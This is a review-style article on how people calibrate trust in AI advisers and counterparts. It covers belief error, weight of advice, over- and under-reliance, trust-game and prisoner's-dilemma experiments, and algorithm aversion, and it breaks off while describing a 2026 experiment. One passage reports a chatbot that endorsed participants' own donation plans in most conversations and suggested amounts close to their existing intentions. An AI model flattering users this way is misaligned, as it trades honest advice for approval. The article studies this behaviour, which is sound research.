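# Trust in AI partners: how people judge reliability, choose whom to work with, and what misplaced trust costs groups

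## What it means to trust a partner the right amount

Researchers in human factors engineering, psychology, computer science and experimental economics study trust in AI partners. An AI partner is an artificial system whose help a person can accept or refuse, such as a chatbot that gives pension advice, a program that scores loan applications, or a software agent that offers to share the proceeds of an investment. Many of the newer ones run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. The person can usually rely on their own judgement or another human instead, and has to choose without knowing exactly how reliable each option is. Researchers ask whether people's expectations of an AI partner match what it delivers, and what individuals and groups lose when they expect too much or too little.

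### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

People use the word "trust" for several things. Trustworthiness is how reliable the partner actually is. Trust is how reliable a person expects the partner to be. Reliance is an act, such as following the partner's advice or choosing that partner over another.

A student who is stuck on an assignment may think the teaching assistant knows the material better than a chatbot does, but still ask the chatbot to avoid admitting her confusion to someone who may be marking her work. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports this gap between trust and reliance, based on interviews with students and sessions in which they thought aloud. The students considered human teachers more experienced and reliable, yet turned to AI more, largely for social reasons. Raising their opinion of the teachers further would not change whom they ask while the social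 barrier remains. The interviews show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is.

People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they don't trust, for instance when they have no other option. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats such "reliance without trust" as evidence that trust and reliance are separate.

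Researchers define trust differently. Lee and See call it an attitude, which rests on beliefs and in turn shapes intentions and behaviour. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust" to mean reliance when a person is vulnerable and has limited control. Defining trust as an expectation is practical because a person can state an expectation as a percentage or a sum of money, and a researcher can then check it against what happened.

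Reliability can also mean either competence or goodwill. An adviser is competent if its advice is usually right. A partner shows goodwill if it returns favours and keeps promises when it could profit by not doing so. A business partner may know exactly what a fair split would be and still keep the money. Lee and See found versions of this distinction throughout the older literature on trust between people. The most influential was a 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who listed ability, integrity and benevolence. For a machine, the corresponding qualities are its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). To judge goodwill in the case of an autopilot, people have to consider its designer, but they can look for goodwill in the conduct of a language-model agent that decides how much money to hand back.

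People seem to care about both warmth and competence in a partner. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a set of experiments in which people played games alongside artificial agents, starts from the finding that humans prefer others who have both qualities. People can strongly prefer to play with one of two agents even when their team scores about the same with either.

### Where the idea of calibration came from

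The idea that trust should match a partner's reliability is older than modern AI. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace it to research on people operating automated systems in industry and other workplaces. Designers of those systems wanted operators to know when to leave the machine alone and when to step in.

Trusting a partner too much or too little can be disastrous. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called the first kind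 of failure "misuse" and the second "disuse".

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, where people expect more than they get, and the area below is what Lee and See call distrust and others call undertrust.

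The simplest measure of distance from the diagonal is the belief error, which is the accuracy or return a person expects minus the one that occurs. If someone expects an adviser to be right 65% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, the belief error is −15 percentage points. Negative errors mean undertrust and positive errors mean overtrust.

Lee and See add two requirements beyond an average belief error of zero. The first is resolution. A person who trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever their average error. The second is specificity, meaning that trust should follow the particular function and moment. Someone who trusts a translation program equally in French and in a language it handles badly may be calibrated on average while trusting it too little in French and too much in the other language.

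### How researchers measure reliance on advice

Most of the evidence on advice comes from the judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") makes the final decision after receiving advice from a person or an AI (the "adviser"). *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, predict one of two outcomes and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see an AI's prediction with an explanation, and give a second prediction and confidence rating. The first answer is the most important part of the design because it records what the person would have done alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of those studies asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

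Where the answer is a number, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes in its summary of the field that people generally shift towards advice, but not very far. The same happens with AI advisers. In the experiment on retirement savings in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants moved their portfolio in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their first choice. Every participant received AI advice, with no human adviser for comparison, and people underweight human advice too, so the result doesn't show a dislike of machines. The right weight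 depends on how good the adviser is compared with you, so 0.3 is too low for a much better adviser and too high for a much worse one.

When answers are either right or wrong, the usual measures are the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong advice that people follow) and the under-reliance rate (the share of right advice that they reject). Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. A person who follows 15 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones has an over-reliance rate of 75% and an under-reliance rate of 10%.

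If the person had already reached the same wrong answer alone, the case still counts as over-reliance, even though the AI's advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer way of counting, introduced in 2023, that leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed use it. The table follows their comparison but omits the odd cases where people abandon an answer the AI has just confirmed.

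| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Counting all cases | Counting disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Wrongly relied on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on self |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Wrongly relied on self |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on the AI |
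| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also hold that when a person and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. They therefore define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own.

### When a wrong belief costs something

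A person who would get 60 of 100 questions right alone works with an AI that gets 80 right. The person believes the AI is right only 65% of the time, so the belief error is −15 points. Because 65 is still more than 60, the person follows the AI, gets 80 right and loses nothing by underestimating it.

Another person, who would get 70 out of 100 right alone, has the same AI and the same belief that it would get 65 right. This person therefore sticks with their own answers and gets 10 fewer right than the AI would have. The error in their belief is the same size as before, and it lowers their score here only because it changes their choice.

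The person's own accuracy acts as a threshold. Misjudging the AI's accuracy is harmless if the believed and true values are both above the threshold or both below it. If the threshold falls between them, the loss is the gap between the AI's true accuracy and the person's own. That gap can't be larger than the error in the person's belief, so small errors can only cause small losses, while the loss from a large error depends on where the threshold falls.

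All this assumes that people know how good they are, and often they don't. Suppose the first person, who is right 60% of the time, thinks the figure is 70%. They now reject the AI and get 20 fewer answers right in every 100, a bigger loss than their error about the AI could have caused. Automation researchers saw this early. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, considered operators' confidence in their own ability alongside their trust in the machine.

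The example also assumes that people follow the AI every time or never. In practice they can pick and choose, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how well they then do:

accuracy with advice = p<sub>H</sub> p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub> (1 − p<sub>AI</sub>) (1 − FAR) + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>) p<sub>AI</sub> HR

Here p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>AI</sub> are the accuracies of the human and the AI. The hit rate, HR, is how often a person who first answered wrong accepts right advice, and the false-alarm rate, FAR, is how often a person who first answered right accepts wrong advice. Multiplying the accuracies assumes the person and the AI make their mistakes independently.

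If the person is 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the formula becomes 0.56 + 0.14 × (1 − FAR) + 0.24 × HR. Someone who accepts all advice scores 80%, someone who accepts none scores 70%, and someone who tosses a coin over each disagreement scores 75%. But a person who accepts three quarters of the right advice and only a quarter of the wrong advice scores 84.5%, better than either the human or the AI alone. Always following the more accurate source is therefore best for a person who can't tell good advice from bad, but someone who can, even imperfectly, may do better by accepting advice selectively.

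Guo and colleagues use this difference to explain two findings that seem to conflict. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance. But when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Changing a person's general level of trust can't fix discrimination loss. They measure both in lost payoff, so confusing two almost equally good sources adds little to the loss.

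### The trust game

Quiz questions test competence. Economists test goodwill with the trust game, whose standard rules appear in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025). A sender receives $10 and can pass any part of it to a receiver. The amount passed triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes *s* and the receiver returns *r*, the sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the receiver with 3*s* − *r*.

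If the sender passes on the full $10, it becomes $30, and if the receiver then returns $15, both players have more than the sender started with. But the receiver can keep all $30, and a sender who expects that will pass on nothing, so the extra $20 is never created. In this game, reliance is what the sender passes on, trust is what the sender expects back, and trustworthiness is what the receiver gives back.

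In the two-player game, the sender decides whether to rely on a single partner. Suppose the sender must pass on everything or nothing, so that investing pays off only if the receiver returns more than $10. A sender who expects $13 from a receiver who would return $19 has a belief error of −$6, but still invests and loses nothing. With a second candidate, the sender must choose whom to rely on. If the sender expects $13 from candidate A and $14 from candidate B, but A would return $19 and B $11, the sender picks B and gives up $8, although either investment beats keeping the money. That $8 is the efficiency loss, defined as the best payoff available in the round minus the payoff obtained. The candidates now compete, so the game can also show whether a trustworthy partner gets chosen.

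In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a game of this kind, in which a selector exchanges messages with two candidates, human or AI, before choosing between them. They also asked selectors how many points they expected each candidate to return. In all-human groups, selectors expected 12.8 points on average and candidates returned 12.3, so people can come close to calibrated trust when they deal only with humans.

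### Why reliance alone does not reveal trust

Many studies infer trust from whether people followed the AI, without asking what they expected. Irlenbusch notes that experiments typically rely on such stand-ins, including advice-taking, delegation and willingness to pay, and warns that calibration "cannot be inferred from use". *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) similarly criticises research on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) for using the weight of advice as an objective measure of trust, when it records behaviour. Counting how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer is weaker still because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, neither count reflects whether the advice was correct.

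People may turn down an AI for very different reasons. They may think it is inaccurate, overrate themselves, dislike dealing with a machine, or object on principle to machines making such decisions. Better information might help with the first two but would do little for the others.

Measuring people's beliefs about a partner separately from their behaviour can help explain why they trust it less. In the trust game in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants trusted the other side 73% of the time when a human made its decisions and 62% of the time when an AI did. They also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative, at 2.08 compared with 2.25 for the human on a scale from 0 to 4, so low expectations are a plausible explanation for their reluctance to trust it.

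Jiang and colleagues saw a similar reluctance with a different cause. When labels showed which candidates were AI, selectors in the first two rounds chose AI candidates 36% of the time and humans 53% of the time. Yet they expected 13.7 points back from the AI candidates and 12.1 from the humans. That difference is too uncertain to show that they expected more from the AI, but lower expectations are unlikely to explain why they avoided it. Someone who saw only the choices would have concluded that both experiments showed undertrust.

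People's ratings of trust may not reflect how they act. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed participants rain forecasts or loan predictions from one system that reported its probabilities in several ways. Ratings of trust on a seven-point scale barely differed between the genuine versions, but people's decisions tracked the predictions more closely in some versions than in others. A trust rating also has no true value to compare it with, so measuring a belief error requires a question with a correct answer, such as "How many of the next 100 answers will be right?" or "How many points will this candidate return?"

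They yield one only where somebody eventually knows the answer. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have applied calibration well beyond such cases. Their example is a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming, whose app correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. Distance was perhaps not what mattered, and nobody can look up which path was best. Advice can also change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging the advice. Quizzes and trust games avoid these difficulties because the experimenter fixes the payoffs and knows the right answer or the amount returned. A person who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may never find out how good the advice was.

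## What people expect of an AI before they have worked with it

People dealing with an AI partner for the first time have no record of its conduct, so they guess from news reports, other software they have used and general ideas about machines. How much those guesses matter depends on the AI's role. With an adviser, the main question is whether it is right, and a person can hear the advice before deciding whether to follow it. With a counterpart, meaning the other side in a deal or a game, the person also has to guess how generous it will be and decide how generously to treat it. People take advice from an AI about as readily as from a human, including many who say they would rather not. They treat AI counterparts worse than human ones, and low expectations explain only part of the difference.

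### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots were common, psychologists had two findings about machine advice that seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do in the program. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

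In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people numerical advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, and labelled the advice as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

Neither the 2015 study nor the 2019 study shows that people start out hostile to algorithms. The aversion in the 2015 study came from people who had seen the algorithm fail, while the participants in the 2019 study had not.

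The tasks also differed, and a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* suggests that this matters a great deal. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Zhou and colleagues pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer an AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to their individual characteristics. For most people, spotting fraud meets both conditions, but psychotherapy doesn't.

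The condition about capability is a belief about competence, so a researcher can compare it with the AI's record. The condition about personal attention can reflect a belief about accuracy or a wish for human contact. A patient may believe that a diagnostic program will overlook her unusual history, and she could be wrong. Or she may want a doctor to listen to her, and the program's accuracy is irrelevant to that.

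Economists make a similar distinction. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, models avoidance of algorithms as coming either from beliefs about ability or from a plain dislike of choosing a machine, which a person would pay to avoid doing. In the accompanying experiment, participants judged answers to economic questions and were given varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. However, an algorithm faces an easier test when people judge its written answers than when they hand it a decision, and dislike of the machine may show only in the second case.

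### What people say they prefer and what they do

Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, reported that investors tended to say they preferred human predictions about the stock market to AI ones. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether such a preference changes how people use the advice they receive.

*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, once before and once after hearing from a randomly assigned adviser. Real money depended on the result. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) reports two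 experiments of this kind, one in which 138 people played 32 rounds and another in which 578 people played 26.

Participants moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, the researchers also measured trust in AI. People who trusted AI less were more likely to ask for a human adviser, but they shifted just as much when the AI advised them.

Random assignment made this result possible, but it also limits how widely the result applies, because participants who disliked AI had to hear its advice anyway. Outside the laboratory, they might never open the chatbot, so their preference would still reduce reliance, but at an earlier step.

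People may prefer a human adviser for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes experiments in which people imagined getting investment advice from a romantic partner, from a partner who had consulted an AI, or from an AI alone. They were more willing to listen to the partner, whether or not the partner had consulted an AI, than to the AI alone. The researchers attribute this to affective trust, roughly the sense that the adviser cares about you. People can reasonably want that and still find a machine's numbers persuasive.

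Opinion and behaviour can also differ in the opposite direction, when people rate the AI higher but act no differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or a machine.

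Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing. But donations averaged £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no adviser, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The experiment couldn't rule out a small effect on donations, but an effect as large as the one on the ratings should have been visible.

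One reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same amount. When they named a sum, chatbots suggested £36.70 on average and humans £35.90. But chatbots named a sum in 64% of conversations and humans in only 33%, so if people had acted on their high opinion of the chatbot, their giving should have risen above the £30 that people gave without advice, and it did not.

Another reason is that the chatbot mostly agreed with people. Maier and colleagues found that it endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and that participants thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative. When the researchers asked the same model the donation question directly, 20 times as a participant and 20 times as an adviser, it chose to give the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it suggested lower amounts, close to what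 people already had in mind. An adviser that agrees with people can earn high ratings without changing their decisions.

People also gave their ratings after the chat, so the ratings mix first expectations with the experience of talking to a fluent, attentive partner that wrote 525 words to the average human's 65. More than a third of the people with a human adviser did not believe they were talking to a human, though leaving them out changed the results little.

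Neither the investment studies nor the donation study shows whether people trusted the AI too much or too little, because Musso and Kappes did not examine the quality of the advice and there is no correct amount to give to charity. Judging that requires a choice with a right answer, which Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. They offered participants two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with money at stake also swayed people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

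Those participants relied on the AI whether it was right or wrong, at a real cost. Telling them that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale did not weaken its influence. Much of the difference between the two results is probably because the bank's chatbot had a fund to sell, whereas the donation chatbot was not instructed to push any amount.

### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

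When an AI gives advice, the person still makes the final decision. In the largest experiment on AI counterparts, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), the AI made the other side's decision. The paper is the journal version of *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, whose trust ratings appeared earlier. Of the experiment's 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games online, and the other 647 tried to tell AI decisions from human ones.

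ChatGPT decided on behalf of a real participant, who received whatever the decision earned, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT took money from a person. In some groups, a random draw gave ChatGPT the decision half the time. In others, participants could delegate to it, and only some of their partners could take that into account. Those partners made two decisions in each situation, one in case they faced a person and one in case they faced ChatGPT. Nobody learned any results between games.

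The games work as follows, with payoffs in points that the researchers converted to pounds:

- In this version of the trust game both players start with 5 points, and the sender passes on either 2 of them, which triple to 6, or none.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator 1.
- In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 1.
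- In the coordination game each player names one of five planets, and they get 5 each if the names match and 2 each if not.
- In the ultimatum game a proposer offers part of 10 points, and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

People treated ChatGPT less favourably in every game.

| Decision | Facing ChatGPT | Facing a person | What ChatGPT did in that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: send the points | 62% | 74% | Often sent them |
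| Trust game: points returned, out of 6 | 2.35 | 2.55 | Returned few |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 49% | 56% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 70% | 76% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game: name the most popular planet | 60% | 69% | Rarely named it |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.53 | 4.81 | Offered more than people did |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.17 | 4.12 | Accepted less than people did |

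The machine penalty is the lower cooperation, trust or payment that people give a partner because it is a machine. Most of the gaps are modest. An index that combines all the decisions by their effect on payoffs fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when the decision was randomly assigned to ChatGPT. The drop was no smaller among the nearly half of participants who had used ChatGPT before. Letting participants personalise the AI that acted for them, by answering seven questions about preferences such as fairness or efficiency, did not reduce the drop either.

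The penalty disappeared when people did not know who was deciding. When players could delegate secretly, their partners treated them in every game much as they treated humans, although the partners expected delegation and players delegated 41% of the time. Low expectations of ChatGPT alone don't easily explain this. Someone who trusts humans 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time, and who thinks there is a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, should trust about 69% of the time, but people's actual choices stayed close to the figure for humans.

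Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure whether they face a human act as if they do. But some of the gap between conditions may come from the study's design. People who knew about the AI's involvement made their two decisions side by side, which encourages them to think about how a machine should differ from a person, while people in the secret condition made only one decision.

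Participants were also willing to use the AI themselves, handing over 38% of their decisions when their partners would know and slightly more when their partners would not know. The 647 raters could rarely tell from the decisions alone when a player had used the AI. They beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, with 56% correct, because ChatGPT never defected in that game. They did better when they could also read the players' and ChatGPT's written reasons, since ChatGPT's were more technical.

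### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of the field, suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, call this "algorithm exploitation" and compared it in Japan and the United States. They recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared their choices with those of 604 Americans from an earlier study that used the same instructions. Each person played one game, once, against either a human or an AI. The researchers told participants that developers were designing the AI to be sensitive to outcomes as people are, and they made it cooperate as often as humans in each participant's country had.

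In one version of the trust game, the player who moves first can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points. If the first player cooperates instead, the second player chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first gets nothing. When the second player was an AI, 79% of first movers in Japan and 78% in the United States trusted it. If anything, they trusted humans less often (68% and 74%).

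Second movers in the United States and Japan responded differently when an AI cooperated first. In the United States, 34% returned the AI's cooperation, while 75% returned a human's. In Japan the figures were 56% and 66%, a gap that could be due to chance. The Japanese sample is too small to prove that people there treat machines and humans identically, but the difference between the countries is statistically clear.

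Expectations can't explain why Americans cooperated less with AI partners than Japanese participants did, because the Americans expected more cooperation from the AI. Before learning what their AI partner had done, 83% of American second movers predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 70% in Japan.

People's feelings about the outcome fit their behaviour better. Those who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans did feel bad about exploiting humans. People often attribute the difference to Japan's animist and Buddhist traditions, in which objects can have souls, but Karpus and colleagues cite surveys that found Japanese people less positive about robots than Westerners. Their experiment, which predates ChatGPT, did not test what causes the difference.

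The same pattern was weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. Americans cooperated with the AI 36% of the time and with humans 49% of the time, while in Japan the two rates were within a percentage point of each other.

In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues summarise, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost that advantage when people knew they were bots.

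People may also be slower to resume cooperating with a machine after a betrayal, though the evidence is thin. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, introduced as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and about 48% with either AI. On a measure of how they responded to friendly moves after cooperation had broken down, they scored 0.44 with the supposed human and 0.36 with the language model.

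The researchers read that score as greater forgiveness, but they define it as the amount of conciliation the opponent had to offer before the participant forgave. By that definition, a higher score would mean less forgiveness. The lower cooperation rate is easier to interpret, although it came mostly from the only 15 men in the experiment. The labels alone also affected how reliable participants thought the AIs were. Of the 30 participants, 18 thought the rule-based AI was more reliable than the language model, although both were the same program.

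### Expecting a machine to be rational

Low expectations of goodwill can go with high expectations of intelligence. In the guessing game, each player picks a number, for example from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If you expect the others to pick at random, the average will be about 50 and your best choice is 33. If you expect them to have worked that out too, your best choice is 22, and each further round of the same reasoning lowers it, next to 15 and eventually towards zero. Zero is the Nash equilibrium, the one choice that nobody would regret if everyone made it.

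In a paid laboratory experiment, the same people played this game against humans and against language models. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, they picked lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who did were mostly the stronger strategic reasoners. They said they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to be inclined to cooperate. Presumably they were thinking that if everyone picks zero, everyone ties.

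People can misjudge an AI by expecting too much rationality, just as they can by expecting too little goodwill. In a game won by the player who guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess, someone who expects AI models to be fully rational may pick zero. If the models choose 20 on average, that person will probably lose to someone who picked 13.

### What better information would change

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect little of it, are willing to exploit machines, or care less about fairness when dealing with one. Of these causes, only low expectations can be inaccurate, in which case better information would correct them.

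In a trust game, the receiver's decision is the best way to separate beliefs from preferences, because the receiver moves last and has nothing left to predict. Americans who kept all 100 points knew that the AI had already cooperated. The players who returned 2.35 points to ChatGPT's side and 2.55 to a human's were also dividing points they already controlled. Both gaps between how people treated AI and humans therefore reflect preferences, and telling these players how reliable the AI is would not close them.

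The stag hunt shows the opposite case. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 7*p* + 1 on average and defecting earns *p* + 4, so cooperation pays more whenever *p* is above one half. ChatGPT cooperated every time. The 30% of players who defected against it got 5 points when they could have had 8, and they hurt the other side as well. Selfishness can't explain that, so most of them must have badly underestimated how likely the AI was to cooperate, and accurate information should help them.

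In the prisoner's dilemma, the same information could backfire. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, and earns 8 instead of 5 by defecting against someone who is certain to cooperate. Learning that ChatGPT always cooperates might reassure people who want to cooperate but fear being cheated. Everyone else would learn that they could safely exploit it.

The low rate of trust in ChatGPT, the experiment's best-known figure, may not be an error. A player gains by sending 2 points only if more than 2 come back, and ChatGPT returned little. People were right to trust it less than they trusted humans, though they had not seen it play and were also cautious in games where it was an exemplary partner. The lower offers to ChatGPT in the ultimatum game are ambiguous for a similar reason. ChatGPT accepted smaller offers than people did, so a proposer who offered it 4.53 points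 instead of 4.81 may have cared less about an equal split or may have correctly guessed that it would accept less.

Participants' answers suggest both motives. They rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and they reported less concern for equality when it decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). Dvorak and colleagues say they cannot tell which motive was at work in each game.

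It is harder to tell exploitation from weak concern for fairness than to tell either from wrong beliefs. One clue is who loses the money. Karpus and colleagues' instructions described the points as the AI's own, so an American who kept them may have reasoned that nobody was worse off. In the ChatGPT game, the AI's losses fell on a real participant, and the gap in what receivers returned was much smaller. The games and samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but this suggests that some exploitation does depend on the belief that a machine's loss harms nobody. Reminding people of the person behind the machine might reduce exploitation but would not eliminate it, since players who knew about that person still gave back less.

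A preference can leave people worse off even when it involves no mistake. In the game that Karpus and colleagues used, a self-interested first mover should cooperate only if the chance of getting 70 points is above 43%, because otherwise the safe 30 points are better. Japanese second movers returned an AI's cooperation 56% of the time, and Americans did so 34% of the time. An AI that had learned these rates and maximized its own points would cooperate with people in Japan but not with people in the United States. American players would then lose the chance to earn 70 or 100 points.

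With advisers, information about quality is more likely to help, but it has limits there too. Participants in *When it really matters* (2026) became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though they could recognise that it was better than a human expert. The buyers of the worse index fund lacked a relevant fact about the funds, but the warning they received was about the seller.

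Whether people's trust is well calibrated also depends on the version of the AI. The AI that returned so little in the trust game was the free version of ChatGPT from January 2023. If a later model returned half of what it received, sending it 2 points would bring back 3, and people would be mistaken to be as reluctant to trust it.

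## How people learn whether an AI adviser is reliable

A person who starts with the wrong idea of an AI adviser can correct it by seeing how the advice turns out. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this learning mostly fails when people can't see the outcome. People revise their opinion of a chatbot when someone tells them the right answers, but without that feedback they can keep following a chatbot that has been wrong every time.

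### How far a few outcomes should move an estimate

A simple count gives a sense of proportion. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the experiments below. Suppose your first expectations of a chatbot are worth as much as having already seen it give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so you expect it to be right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then amounts to adding each new outcome to the tally:

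estimated reliability = (8 + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + all answers seen)

Four errors lower the estimate by 23 points, from 80% to 57% (8 ÷ 14). Four successes raise it by only 6 points, to 86% (12 ÷ 14), because you already expected the chatbot to succeed. When trust starts high, errors change it more than the same number of successes.

The estimate also moves less if it was firm to begin with. If your expectations carried as much weight as having seen 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, you would start at the same 80%, but four errors would only lower your estimate to 77%. So a person who has used a chatbot every day for two years can reasonably keep nearly the same opinion of it after a few errors in one afternoon.

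If people can't see any outcomes, they have nothing to add to the tally, and their estimate stays at 80% however often the chatbot is wrong. Ground-truth feedback, which means finding out the right answer after the decision, therefore matters. People also need to know whose outcomes they are counting, which is harder in a mixed group of people and machines.

People who reject an AI's advice sometimes can't find out whether it was right. A driver who ignores a suggested route, for example, rarely learns whether it would have been faster. People who trust an adviser too little can therefore stop getting the evidence that would correct them, while people who trust it too much will run into some of its failures and can learn from those that are visible.

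### Advisers that were always, half the time or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that varied the adviser's record and whether people learned the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether a real billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first two experiments, people got 49% right, about what guessing would produce.

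Participants then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

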